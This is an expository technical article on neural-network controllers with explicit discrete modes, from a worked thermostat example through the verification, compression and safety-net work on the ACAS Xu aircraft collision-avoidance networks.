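# Learned controllers with explicit discrete modes

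## What a mode is and where a designer can put one

A controller is a rule that maps what a system observes, together with any memory it keeps, to its next action. Thermostats, autopilots and robot arms all have one. Many controllers act in distinct modes. A car's speed control may be holding a speed, braking or idle, and it responds differently to the same speedometer reading in each mode. In older designs, an engineer wrote the modes into the program. Engineers now also train neural networks as controllers, and a trained network can behave as though it had modes even though nothing in it is labelled "braking". A designer who wants to see the modes can try to extract them from the finished network, or can build them in from the start, with a named variable that records which mode is active at every moment. The second approach produces a learned controller with explicit discrete modes. Designers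 hope this lets people prove or read things about the controller that they otherwise couldn't. The controller usually loses some performance or flexibility, and how much varies a good deal between designs.

### Policies and reinforcement learning

Machine-learning researchers call a controller a policy. The standard setting for studying policies is the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and reward r, a number that scores the step. "Markov" means that the state is assumed to contain everything about the past that affects the future, so a policy that observes the state needs no memory of earlier steps.

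Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The learning program tries actions, collects rewards, and adjusts the policy to raise the total reward it can expect. This total is usually discounted, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The designer supplies the reward, but nobody supplies the right action for each state. If the policy is a neural network, training adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next.

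Real controllers rarely observe the whole state, so many keep a memory. Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, write such a policy as a function that takes an observation and a memory and returns an action and the next memory. Modes are a special case of this memory. A mode is one value of a discrete variable that determines which control rule is in force, and the switching rule is the set of conditions under which the controller changes mode. A mode is explicit if it is stored in a named variable that anyone can read while the system runs, and implicit if it exists only in a network's weights or activations, the numbers its units compute as it runs.

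### A thermostat with two modes

For example, a thermostat might check the temperature once a minute and have two modes, On and Off. The room warms by 0.5 degrees a minute in On and cools by 0.2 degrees a minute in Off. The switching rule is to turn the heating on at or below 19 degrees, turn it off at or above 21, and otherwise leave it as it was.

Once the temperature is between the thresholds, it always stays between 18.8 and 21.5. We can show this by assuming that it is strictly between 18.8 and 21.5 at some check and working out where it can be a minute later.

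- At 19 or below, the heating goes on, and the room ends the minute above 19.3 and no higher than 19.5.
- At 21 or above, the heating goes off, and the room ends the minute at 20.8 or more and below 21.3.
- Between 19 and 21, the mode decides. In Off the room loses 0.2 degrees and ends above 18.8, and in On it gains 0.5 and ends below 21.5.

Every case lands back inside the range, and the temperature moves in a straight line between checks, so it never gets out.

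The argument for the bound relied only on the heating being on at 19 or below and off at 21 or above, so what the controller remembers between those temperatures made no difference. The memory protects the heater from frequent restarts. Once the cycle has settled, the heating runs for four or five minutes and then stays off for ten to thirteen. A rule with no memory, on below 20 and off otherwise, would hold the room more tightly, between 19.8 and 20.5, but it would restart the heater every three or four minutes.

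The standard control-theory model for systems like this one is the hybrid automaton, which combines a finite set of modes with continuous dynamics in each mode and conditions for switching. Henzinger (1996), in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, draws it as a graph. Each node is a mode, with an equation for how the physical variables change in that mode and a condition that must hold for the system to remain there. Each arrow is a switch, with a condition that permits it. His example is also a thermostat, but with a looser rule, under which the heater may come on once the temperature drops below 19 and must come on by the time it reaches 18. This leeway lets one model cover real thermostats that react at different speeds. The same scheme covers the once-a-minute thermostat with one extra variable, a clock that resets at each check.

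### The same thermostat inside a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network carries numbers forward from one step to the next, so it can remember. Here is a very small one that does the thermostat's job. It has a single memory value h, which starts at 0. At each check it reads the temperature T and computes

h′ = min(1, max(0, 10 × (19.1 + 1.9h − T)))

The network turns the heating on if h′ is at least one half, and keeps h′ as the new h. With h at 0, a reading of 19.0 gives 1 and a reading of 19.1 gives 0. With h at 1, a reading of 20.9 gives 1 and a reading of 21.0 gives 0. If the sensor reports tenths of a degree, this network and the thermostat behave identically.

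To prove the same temperature bound, an analyst must now first show that the memory h stays within a suitable range. The bound requires the heating to be off at 21 degrees, but if h were 2, the heating would stay on until nearly 23. The analyst can rule out such values with an inductive invariant, which *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) defines as a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here "h lies between 0 and 1" is an inductive invariant, because h starts at 0 and the formula clips every later value to that range. Any T of 19 or below then gives h′ = 1, any T of 21 or above gives h′ = 0, and the three cases from before still hold.

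I chose those weights to make the proof easy.

A trained network may instead spread its memory over dozens of activations, none of which means "on" by itself, so the analyst needs bounds on all of them together. One method is unrolling, which copies the network once for every time step and treats the chain of copies as a single network without memory. Jacoby and colleagues point out that verification time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so unrolling suits small networks and short runs. Their alternative keeps one copy, replaces each memory value with an ordinary input, and uses an invariant to limit the range of that input. It was orders of magnitude faster on speaker-recognition benchmarks. The hard part is finding the invariant. No algorithm can do this in general, so their program tries candidates built from fixed templates. If a candidate is too loose, the check can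 fail even though the network satisfies the property being checked.

The more recent *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes the reachable states directly. It tracks the hidden values along with the physical state and obtains the exact set of states the system can reach after a given number of steps. The networks use units that output zero for any negative input, and each unit whose input could fall on either side of zero adds a yes-or-no variable to the calculation. The number of these variables grows with the size of the network, the range of starting states and the number of steps. The user can cap it, but the computed set is then larger, though it still contains every reachable state. One example follows a network with ten hidden units up to step five, whereas the thermostat's three short cases cover every future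 minute. The method also assumes that a second recurrent network stands in for the physical system, so the guarantee depends on how closely that network matches the real system.

### Properties of one step and properties over time

Both thermostat proofs combined two kinds of claim. "At 19 degrees or below, the output is on" is an open-loop property, a claim about the controller's output for given inputs at a single step. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) likewise describes open-loop verification as checking a network's output over a specified set of inputs. "The room stays between 18.8 and 21.5 degrees" is a closed-loop property, a claim about what happens over time when the controller and the physical system act on each other.

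Open-loop properties don't guarantee closed-loop ones. If a new heater warms the room by 3 degrees a minute and the controller is unchanged, every open-loop property still holds, but a room at 20.9 degrees with the heating on will be at 23.9 by the next check. A closed-loop proof needs a model of the physical system and must also track what the controller is currently doing. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) therefore pairs the physical variables with the current command in each reachable state when checking whether a system can reach an unsafe state within a set time.

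Some closed-loop properties refer to the modes. *HyLTL* (2013), which presents a logic for stating properties of hybrid systems, gives two thermostat examples: the room stays between 15 and 25 degrees, and the heater never turns on above 21. Stating the second property requires a model in which turning on is a definite event.

### Three choices that come apart

A designer who wants modes has to settle which modes exist, when the controller switches between them, and what it does in each. The designer can write any of these by hand or have it learned, but writing one by hand does not make the others readable.

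Suppose the thermostat has a named variable with the values On and Off, and a trained network controls when it changes. Anyone can read the variable, but the reason it changed at 20.4 degrees is still obscure. If the network has no other memory, the variable does make the proof simpler, because the proof has to cover only two memory values and needs no invariant over activations.

Suppose instead that an engineer writes the thresholds and a network sets the heater's power within each mode. The switching rules are readable, but the network could still run the heater at low power in the mode labelled Off, and the room might keep warming past 21.5 degrees. If the modes are also learned, the mode variable may have a value such as 3, with no label to explain it, and someone has to work out what the controller does in that mode.

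In *LEMCA*, a recent robotics system by Krishna, Pacelli and Jayaraman (2026), a language model proposes designs as short programs, each listing the modes, the sensors available in each mode, the switching rule and the initial mode. For the task of swinging a pole upright and balancing it, the search settled on two modes, with better sensing for the swing than for the balance. The written switching rule uses simulator information that the controller's sensors don't supply directly. So after training one network per mode under the written rule, *LEMCA* trains further networks to imitate the rule's switches from sensor data, then adjusts the controllers to suit the imitation. In most settings, the resulting designs reduce the resources used for sensing and computing by at least 20 percent against comparable single-mode designs. A person can read the modes and the written switching rule, but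 a network that only approximates this rule determines when the controller switches.

Learned parts can also be readable. The policies of Inala and colleagues switch modes when a condition such as "distance to the car in front is at most 0.31" holds, and both the form of the condition and the number in it were learned. Comparing the four designs shows that whether people can read a part is separate from whether it was learned or set by a designer.

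| Design | Set of modes | Switching rule | Behaviour within a mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Written by hand | Written by hand | Written by hand |
| Trained recurrent network | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit |
| Krishna and colleagues, pole task | Proposed by a language model, readable | Written as a program, then imitated by a network | Learned network |
| Inala and colleagues | Learned, at most four in their tests | Learned, readable conditions | Learned, readable formulas |

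We can therefore ask three questions about any controller of this sort. Which parts did people fix by hand, and did those include the modes and the switching rule? What can people prove about the controller or read from it as a result? What performance or flexibility did the design lose in exchange?

### Mode confusion

In the middle question, "read" can apply to people other than the engineer with access to the program. Mode confusion occurs when a person's belief about the active mode is wrong. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, describe it as a mismatch between the system's behaviour and the user's mental model of it. In their example, a machine has four modes, but the user knows of only three. The user's mental model stops matching the machine after the second input, but the machine does nothing unexpected until the fourth. A person can therefore be wrong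 about the mode for some time before anything reveals the error.

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes an incident with a car's cruise control. Degani set it at 40 miles per hour in slow traffic, later pressed the accelerator to drive at 60, and after about ten miles had forgotten that it was engaged. When he let the car slow down on the exit ramp, the cruise control took over again just below 40, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an empty intersection. The car had no indicator for the active mode, and its switches looked the same whether the cruise control was waiting to resume or only turned on. Andre and Degani conclude that even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have told the difference without remembering what he had done earlier.

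The cruise control's modes were explicit in the engineering sense, but that did not help the driver. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) reports that the design flaws behind such confusion include mode changes the user did not command and poor feedback when the mode changes. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that displays show the current mode, how the system works in that mode, and the conditions under which it will move to another. A named variable is enough to supply the current mode, but if a network decides when to switch, the designer may have no short statement of the conditions to display.

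## ACAS Xu: the previous advisory selects the neural network

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second it issues one of five instructions, called advisories, and its choice depends partly on the previous one. In one experimental version, each previous advisory has its own set of neural networks, so the previous advisory is an explicit mode. Researchers have been trying to prove properties of these networks since 2017, and have had more success with single steps than with whole encounters.

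### The lookup table

Engineers call the aircraft that carries the system the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder. The part of ACAS Xu that advises turns has seven inputs:

- the distance between the two aircraft
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which is 0 if they are already level
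- the previous advisory

The five advisories are clear of conflict (no turn), weak left and weak right (a turn of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second).

The designers computed when to issue each advisory instead of writing the rules by hand. They modelled encounters as a Markov decision process that penalises both collisions and needless alerts. They then calculated the expected cost of each advisory by dynamic programming, which works backward from later situations to earlier ones, so that each cost accounts for what the system will do next. They stored these costs in a lookup table for every point on a grid of situations. In flight, the system finds the nearest grid point and issues the advisory with the lowest cost.

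The previous advisory is one of the grid's dimensions, so the table can recommend different turns for the same positions and speeds. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues write in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* that this input is there to keep the advisories consistent. It serves roughly the same purpose as the thermostat's memory.

### From one table to 45 networks

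*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) describes the table as covering 120 million situations, with five scores for each. The paper says the table originally took up hundreds of gigabytes, and still took up more than 2 gigabytes after grid points were removed where the scores vary smoothly. It proposes replacing the table with a single neural network that takes all seven inputs and outputs the five scores.

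The best and second-best scores are often close, so a small error can change the advisory. With an ordinary training objective, the network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74 percent of the time. Julian and colleagues then increased the penalty for errors that could change the ranking, which raised the figure to between 90 and 94 percent. The network needed about a thousandth of the table's storage and outperformed the table on their measures of safety and operation over 1.5 million simulated encounters. They also warned of "significant certification concerns" with neural networks.

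A later version divided the work among 45 smaller networks to speed up each lookup (*Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). There is one network for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds). Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 units, and outputs a score for each advisory. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

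Counting the weights gives 13,305 parameters per network, or just under 600,000 for all 45. The single network is about the same size, so the split doesn't reduce storage, but the system now runs only one forty-fifth of the parameters at each step. Each small network also has only 300 units to analyse, whereas any single network with six hidden layers and 600,000 parameters must have at least 1,500.

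These networks are a research prototype that compresses an early version of the table. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* explains that the official ACAS Xu design, developed by the standards committee RTCA SC-147, reads its advisories from lookup tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) also describes the tables as the certified logic used in operation, and the networks as approximations. There are now five tables, one for each previous advisory, with nearly 90 million situations in each. So the previous advisory selects the next rule in the official system too, and the designers of the networks inherited this part of the split. They chose to divide by τ themselves, which was perhaps not the best choice, since Boniol and colleagues found that τ has little influence on the advisories in the tables.

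### Three seconds of an encounter

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) prints second-by-second records of several simulated encounters. In one, an intruder crosses from the ownship's left while the two aircraft approach the same altitude. The table below shows the fifth, sixth and seventh steps. The records list only the networks and the advisories, so the scores are invented to illustrate the comparison.

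| | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 54,815 feet | 53,264 feet | 51,723 feet |
| Previous advisory | Clear of conflict | Clear of conflict | Weak right |
| τ | 71 seconds | 70 seconds | 69 seconds |
| Network in use | Clear of conflict, 80 seconds | Clear of conflict, 60 seconds | Weak right, 60 seconds |
| Score for clear of conflict | **10** | 13 | 16 |
| Score for weak left | 14 | 15 | 18 |
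| Score for weak right | 12 | **11** | **9** |
| Score for strong left | 19 | 20 | 22 |
| Score for strong right | 17 | 16 | 12 |
| New advisory | Clear of conflict | Weak right | Weak right |

At step 5 the previous advisory is clear of conflict and τ is closest to 80, so the system runs the network for that pair. Clear of conflict has the lowest score, so the ownship flies straight on. A second later τ is 70, halfway between 60 and 80, and the system rounds down. The new network gives weak right the lowest score, so the ownship starts to turn and the system stores weak right as the previous advisory. At step 7 τ still rounds to 60, but the system runs a different network because the previous advisory has changed.

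The previous advisory and τ together select the network. The system gets τ from the sensors and rounds it. The previous advisory is the controller's only memory. People chose its five possible values, and ordinary code stores the current value and looks up the matching network, so the set of modes and the memory are both outside the networks.

However, a network chooses the next advisory, so the switching rule is learned. Nobody wrote a condition for changing from clear of conflict to weak right, and finding that condition requires analysing the network in use. This is the same arrangement as in the thermostat where a trained network controls when the readable On/Off variable changes.

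A learned switching rule can also undo the consistency that the memory should provide. In another of Bak and Tran's records, the advisory alternates between strong right and weak right for four seconds because the network for each advisory outputs the other. An analyst who looked at only one of these networks would not see the alternation.

### Ten properties of single steps

Each network covers one previous advisory and one value of τ, so an analyst can state a property about a particular mode by picking the matching network. Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties and tested them with Reluplex, an algorithm that searches for an input that violates a property. If no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the region it covers, including those a simulation would never try.

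The search is hard because each unit either passes its input on or, if the input is negative, outputs zero. If we knew which case applied to every unit, the network would reduce to linear equations, and standard methods could solve the problem quickly. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so it has no known fast solution. Reluplex avoids most of the combinations. It temporarily allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs them as it goes, and considers the two cases separately only for a unit it has repaired five times. It often had to do this for only about a tenth of the units before it could work out the rest.

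| Property | Networks tested | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | All 45 | Holds on 41, no answer on 4 |
| 2. In the same situation, clear of conflict never has the worst score | The 36 with a previous advisory other than clear of conflict | Holds on 1, fails on 35 |
| 3. If the intruder is just ahead and approaching, clear of conflict is not the best advisory | 42, leaving out clear of conflict at 60, 80 and 100 seconds | Holds on all |
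| 4. The same, if the intruder is just ahead and flying away more slowly | The same 42 | Holds on all |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is strong right | Clear of conflict, 0 seconds | Holds |
| 6. If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is clear of conflict | Clear of conflict, 0 seconds | Holds |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Clear of conflict, 100 seconds | No answer |
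| 8. If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, the advisory is weak left or clear of conflict | Weak left, 100 seconds | Fails |
| 9. If the intruder is near, the advisory is strong left, even after weak right | Weak right, 5 seconds | Holds |
| 10. If the intruder is far away, the advisory is clear of conflict | Strong left, 20 seconds | Holds |

Each property also limits the speeds and angles, so the table's descriptions are looser than the formal versions. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that its answers are not strictly guaranteed because of rounding errors.

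The failure of property 8 exposed a real fault. Reluplex found an input where the network disagreed with the lookup table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network. They judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. I find this only partly convincing, because property 2 fails only where clear of conflict ranks last, and the bias explains only why it might not rank first.

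Even the properties that hold are weak evidence of safety. Property 3 covers aircraft between 1,500 and 1,800 feet apart that are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. They will meet in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn moves the ownship only a little over 20 feet sideways. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues point out that Property 1's threshold of 1,500 is an artefact of how the networks score advisories, and that it would make more sense to require the networks to select clear of conflict. Boniol and colleagues have since found that several of the ten properties fail on the lookup tables themselves.

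The properties have nevertheless become a standard test for verification software. In 2017, checking property 1 took more than four and a half days in total, and checking property 6 on its single network took about 50 hours. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) allows 116 seconds per check. It applies the first four properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 checks.

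Other recent work bounds the probability of a violation instead of checking whether one exists. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) does this for property 2, but it states the property as forbidding clear of conflict from being the best advisory, when the original forbids it from being the worst. This error matters little for comparing software, but it would seriously mislead anyone who took the result as evidence about aircraft.

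### Following an encounter forward

Switching among networks makes it harder to prove the closed-loop property that the aircraft stay apart. Suppose an analyst knows only that the intruder is somewhere in a region. If the network would issue weak right for part of that region and clear of conflict for the rest, the analyst must follow both possibilities, because each advisory moves the ownship differently and selects a different network for the next step. With five possible advisories each second, one starting region could produce 5²⁰ branches, or about 95 trillion, after 20 seconds.

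The explicit memory does help to organise the branches. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* describes each branch as a box, with an interval for every physical variable, together with one advisory. When there are more than five boxes, the program merges the two closest ones that share an advisory, and it repeats this until five remain. Because merged boxes always share an advisory, each box still determines which network runs next. However, a merged box also contains situations that can't occur, and these can make a safe encounter look dangerous.

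In the test, both aircraft were at the same altitude, so only the five networks for τ = 0 were used. The ownship flew at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600, and the intruder first appeared 8,000 feet away. The program divided the possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 boxes, and split a box further if it couldn't prove it safe. After about 12 days, it had proved 90.3 percent of the starting states safe. The remaining 9.7 percent may also be safe, since the method can't distinguish a real collision from one introduced by the oversized boxes. The proved share was lowest, at about 75 percent, for intruders approaching from the left or right.

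Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used star sets, which can have slanted edges and so fit the reachable positions more closely than boxes. They call switching between networks the largest challenge. They tested ten encounters, again at equal altitude, with fixed speeds and a new advisory every two seconds. One of their two programs split a set whenever more than one advisory was possible. This worked even when the ownship could start anywhere in a strip 10,000 feet long and 400 feet wide, because each split leaves smaller sets, which are less likely to need splitting again. The other program allowed only 100 feet of uncertainty in each direction. It still ran out of memory when the intruder chased the ownship from behind, so they dropped the uncertainty in one direction for that case. They found all ten encounters safe with both programs.

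### Searching backward from a collision

Neither of these analyses covered the full range of speeds. Bak and Tran set out to cover all of it, working backward from every possible collision to look for encounters that could lead to it. They counted as a collision any moment when the aircraft are level and less than 500 feet apart.

The assumed conditions are also much easier than those a real system would face. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory instantly, and both aircraft keep a constant speed, with the intruder flying straight.

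Their method depends on quantization, which here means rounding the positions, speeds and headings before they enter the network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so the analyst can run it on each one instead of reasoning about its neurons. Bak and Tran note that such a network behaves like a large lookup table.

1. Take a small region of collision states, and assume which advisory the ownship was following and whether the aircraft were already level or converging in altitude.
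2. Run the motion backward for one second under that advisory. The turn rate is constant during the second, which makes it possible to calculate the earlier region exactly.
3. Consider each of the five advisories that could have come before. Run the matching network on every rounded state in the earlier region, and keep the states where it issues the advisory assumed in step 1.
4. Repeat with the states that remain, until there are none left or the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. That is the system's maximum range, so an encounter could begin there.

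If the search runs out of states for every starting region, the quantized system is safe. Step 3 is practical because the memory is explicit. The search has to consider only five possible values for the controller's memory one second earlier. A recurrent network with dozens of memory values would not have such a short list of possibilities.

Bak and Tran first tried the whole operating range, with positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. They needed 4 regions to cover the collision circle, 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed, 240 headings, 5 advisories and 2 vertical cases, for a total of 1,267,200 starting partitions.

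The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. To check whether rounding had caused these collisions, Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

In one of these encounters, the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system orders a right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, and the aircraft collide 56 seconds later. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range, or adding an advisory that forbids turning. But the ownship covers almost 7,900 feet in those 56 seconds, so better turns within the existing range would probably have prevented the collision.

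In another, more worrying encounter, a fast intruder is coming up from behind, and the ownship has already cleared the intruder's path. The system then orders a turn back into that path, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

### A proof for fast aircraft

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They also rounded more finely, to 250 feet and 50 feet per second. This time the search found no way to reach a collision. It checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors.

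This proves that the quantized system is safe at those speeds, under the assumptions above. The original networks might still issue a different advisory for some unrounded input, so anyone relying on the proof would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. The proof also rules out collisions only at whole seconds. Two aircraft that meet head-on at a combined 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot collision circle in half a second, and could do so between two of those times. Bak and Tran say their method could be extended to cover the time in between.

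The guarantee does not extend much further. For ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the search found a collision in the quantized system, and after finer rounding it found one in the original networks at 964 feet per second. This encounter, shown in the table of three steps above, ends at step 76 with the aircraft 498.5 feet apart, just inside the 500-foot limit. I would not rely much on this one case, because Bak and Tran give 50 seconds as the sixth value of τ where Katz and colleagues give 40, and the difference changes which network runs in ten of the 76 steps. The discrepancy does not affect the collisions between level aircraft, because those encounters use only the networks for τ = 0.

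Slowing the intruder down didn't guarantee safety either. In one encounter it flies at only 390 feet per second, and the aircraft collide after 159 seconds. Shortly before the collision, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship and its angle jumps from −180 degrees to 180. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think the jump in angle likely caused the collision. An engineer writing the switching rule by hand could make the same mistake, but a reviewer could at least check the written condition.

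The backward search is also fast compared with earlier closed-loop proofs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that the early proofs were for HCAS and VCAS, two open-source relatives of ACAS Xu. The HCAS proof fixed both speeds, used fewer and smaller networks, and took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran analysed the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds and proved the quantized system safe in 60.6 seconds, though on a machine with many processors.

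### What random simulation misses

Julian and colleagues had tested their network on 1.5 million simulated encounters, so Bak and Tran checked whether that many random simulations would have found the collisions. For each vertical case, they ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million simulations without sensor noise, drawing the starting states uniformly from the whole operating range.

| | Level aircraft | Converging altitudes |
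|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in any simulated collision | 452 feet per second | 343 feet per second |
| Fastest ownship in a collision found by backward search | 882 feet per second | 964 feet per second |

For level aircraft, a single batch would very likely have shown that collisions happen, but it would have been misleading about the conditions under which they happen. Even 150 million simulations produced no collisions in which the ownship flew faster than 452 feet per second, so an engineer might have concluded that faster aircraft were safe. With converging altitudes, most batches would have found no collisions.

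Developers often judge these systems in simulation by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without the system over many encounters. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions, as happened when the system turned the ownship back into the intruder's path.

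## ACAS Xu: restoring exact agreement with the tables

The ACAS Xu networks replace lookup tables that cover millions of situations, so one way to judge a network is to count how often its advisory matches the table's. Boniol and colleagues did this for five of the 45 networks, one for each previous advisory. The networks matched the table in 92 to 99 percent of situations where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of those where it was a turn.

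An average over the whole table hides this gap because most of the table is easy. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues found in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021) that 95 percent of advisories are clear of conflict when the aircraft are more than 10,000 feet apart, but only 15 percent are when they are within 5,000 feet. A controller that never ordered a turn would therefore be right 95 percent of the time at the longer range.

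The networks may be somewhat better than Boniol and colleagues' figures suggest. They were trained on an early table with 24 million situations for each previous advisory, whereas the tables in the comparison have nearly 90 million each. Some of the disagreement could come from changes to the tables rather than training errors, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. The single large network of 2016 reproduced 90 to 94 percent of the turns in the table it was trained on.

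Exact agreement matters partly because regulators have to approve these systems. The tables belong to the published standard, so a replacement that always gives the same advisory as the tables can rely on the evidence that supports them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency also wants evidence that covers a learned component's whole operating range, which testing on a sample can't provide. But the tables are finite, so engineers can check a network against every entry and correct it wherever the two differ.

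### Storing the network's mistakes

A safety net does this by pairing the network with a store of its errors.

1. Train a network on every entry in the table. Nobody needs to hold back data for testing, because the network only has to memorise the table.
2. Run the trained network on every entry and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. Store every situation where the two differ, together with the table's advisory.
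4. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest entry and look for it in the store. If it is there, issue the stored advisory. If not, run the network.

The combined system matches the table on every entry, because step 2 confirmed the network's answer for each entry outside the store. This works however inaccurate the network is, provided that the flight computer reproduces the outputs from step 2, but a less accurate network needs a larger store.

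In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, the open-source relatives of ACAS Xu. Sizes are in MiB, a unit slightly larger than a megabyte.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations in the table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
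| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The VCAS networks are wrong in only 2.23 percent of situations, but that leaves more than 800,000 exceptions to store. Each takes about 280 bytes, partly because the store has to record which situation it refers to. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB.

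### What happens between grid points

The guarantee covers only the situations listed in the table. The HCAS grid has entries for intruders 40,000 and 48,000 feet away and none in between, so the system treats an intruder 43,900 feet away as if it were 40,000 feet away. Directions in the grid are 9 degrees apart, so at 40,000 feet the intruder can be more than 3,000 feet to one side of the position the system looks up. The safety net issues the advisory for the nearest entry, but its construction does not show that this advisory suits the intruder's real position.

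According to Christensen and colleagues, the original tables interpolate scores between entries, so the rounding is a departure from them. However, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) say in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the original system also uses the nearest entry. If so, the rounding matches the original system.

The 2021 version by Damour and colleagues did cover the space between entries. They divided it into boxes with table entries at the corners. For each box, they used verification software to try to prove that every advisory the network could issue inside it was one the table gave at some corner. They first ran a fast program called DeepPoly, then used slower, more exact ones, including Reluplex, on the boxes it couldn't settle. If the proof failed, they added the box to the store.

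This guarantee is looser in one respect. If a box has weak left at one corner and clear of conflict at another, the network may issue either advisory anywhere in the box, including the wrong one at a corner. Establishing the guarantee also takes a lot of computation. Damour and colleagues fixed both speeds and considered only level aircraft, which left 304,000 boxes. Covering the full range of speeds, still only for level aircraft, would have taken about 36.8 million boxes.

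### Why the small sizes don't carry over

Christensen and colleagues warn that the sizes they report are not estimates for a production system. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standard covers speeds up to about 1,000, and HCAS also has a shorter range and a simpler record of the previous advisory. With a grid about as fine as the open-source one, the full ACAS Xu standard would need roughly 1.2 billion situations per network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. Even if the networks still got 99.65 percent of these right, each would need to store about 4 million exceptions, and the standard's richer decision rule would probably make the networks less accurate.

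The reported savings also depend on the baseline. Christensen and colleagues report reductions of almost a thousandfold for HCAS and more than tenfold for VCAS, but they measure both against the 4 GiB needed for the ACAS X tables. The tables that these safety nets replace are smaller, about 41 MiB for HCAS and 1.2 GiB for VCAS at four bytes per score, so the savings are closer to ninefold and sixfold.

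### Binary decision diagrams

Boniol and colleagues compressed the official tables with binary decision diagrams instead of a neural network. A binary decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which different paths can lead to the same later question.

Their example is the formula (x and y) or (y and z). Suppose x means "the intruder is ahead", y means "the intruder is near" and z means "the intruder is closing in", and the system should turn when the formula is true. A full decision tree that tests x, then z, then y contains seven tests (one of x, two of z and four of y), most of which are unnecessary.

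- If the intruder is ahead or closing in, the answer depends only on whether it is near. This accounts for three of the four questions about y, so a single copy can replace all three.
- If it is neither ahead nor closing in, the system won't turn whether or not it is near, so the fourth question about y can go.
- If it is ahead, both answers to "is it closing in?" now lead to the same question, so that one can go too.

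Three questions remain. Is the intruder ahead? If not, is it closing in? If the answer to either is yes, is it near? Asking in the order x, y, z would take four questions.

For ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues wrote the six inputs other than the previous advisory as 30 binary digits, which become the questions. They numbered the grid so that neighbouring values differ in only one digit, which helps neighbouring situations share parts of the diagram. They built one diagram per table and used software to search for a good order for the questions. For the table used after a strong right advisory, this cut the diagram from 902,180 questions to 483,638. They turned the diagrams into ordinary program code and checked it against every entry in the tables.

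| | Lookup table | Networks alone | Decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for one previous advisory | 944 MB | 0.5 MB | 1.8 to 2.8 MB |
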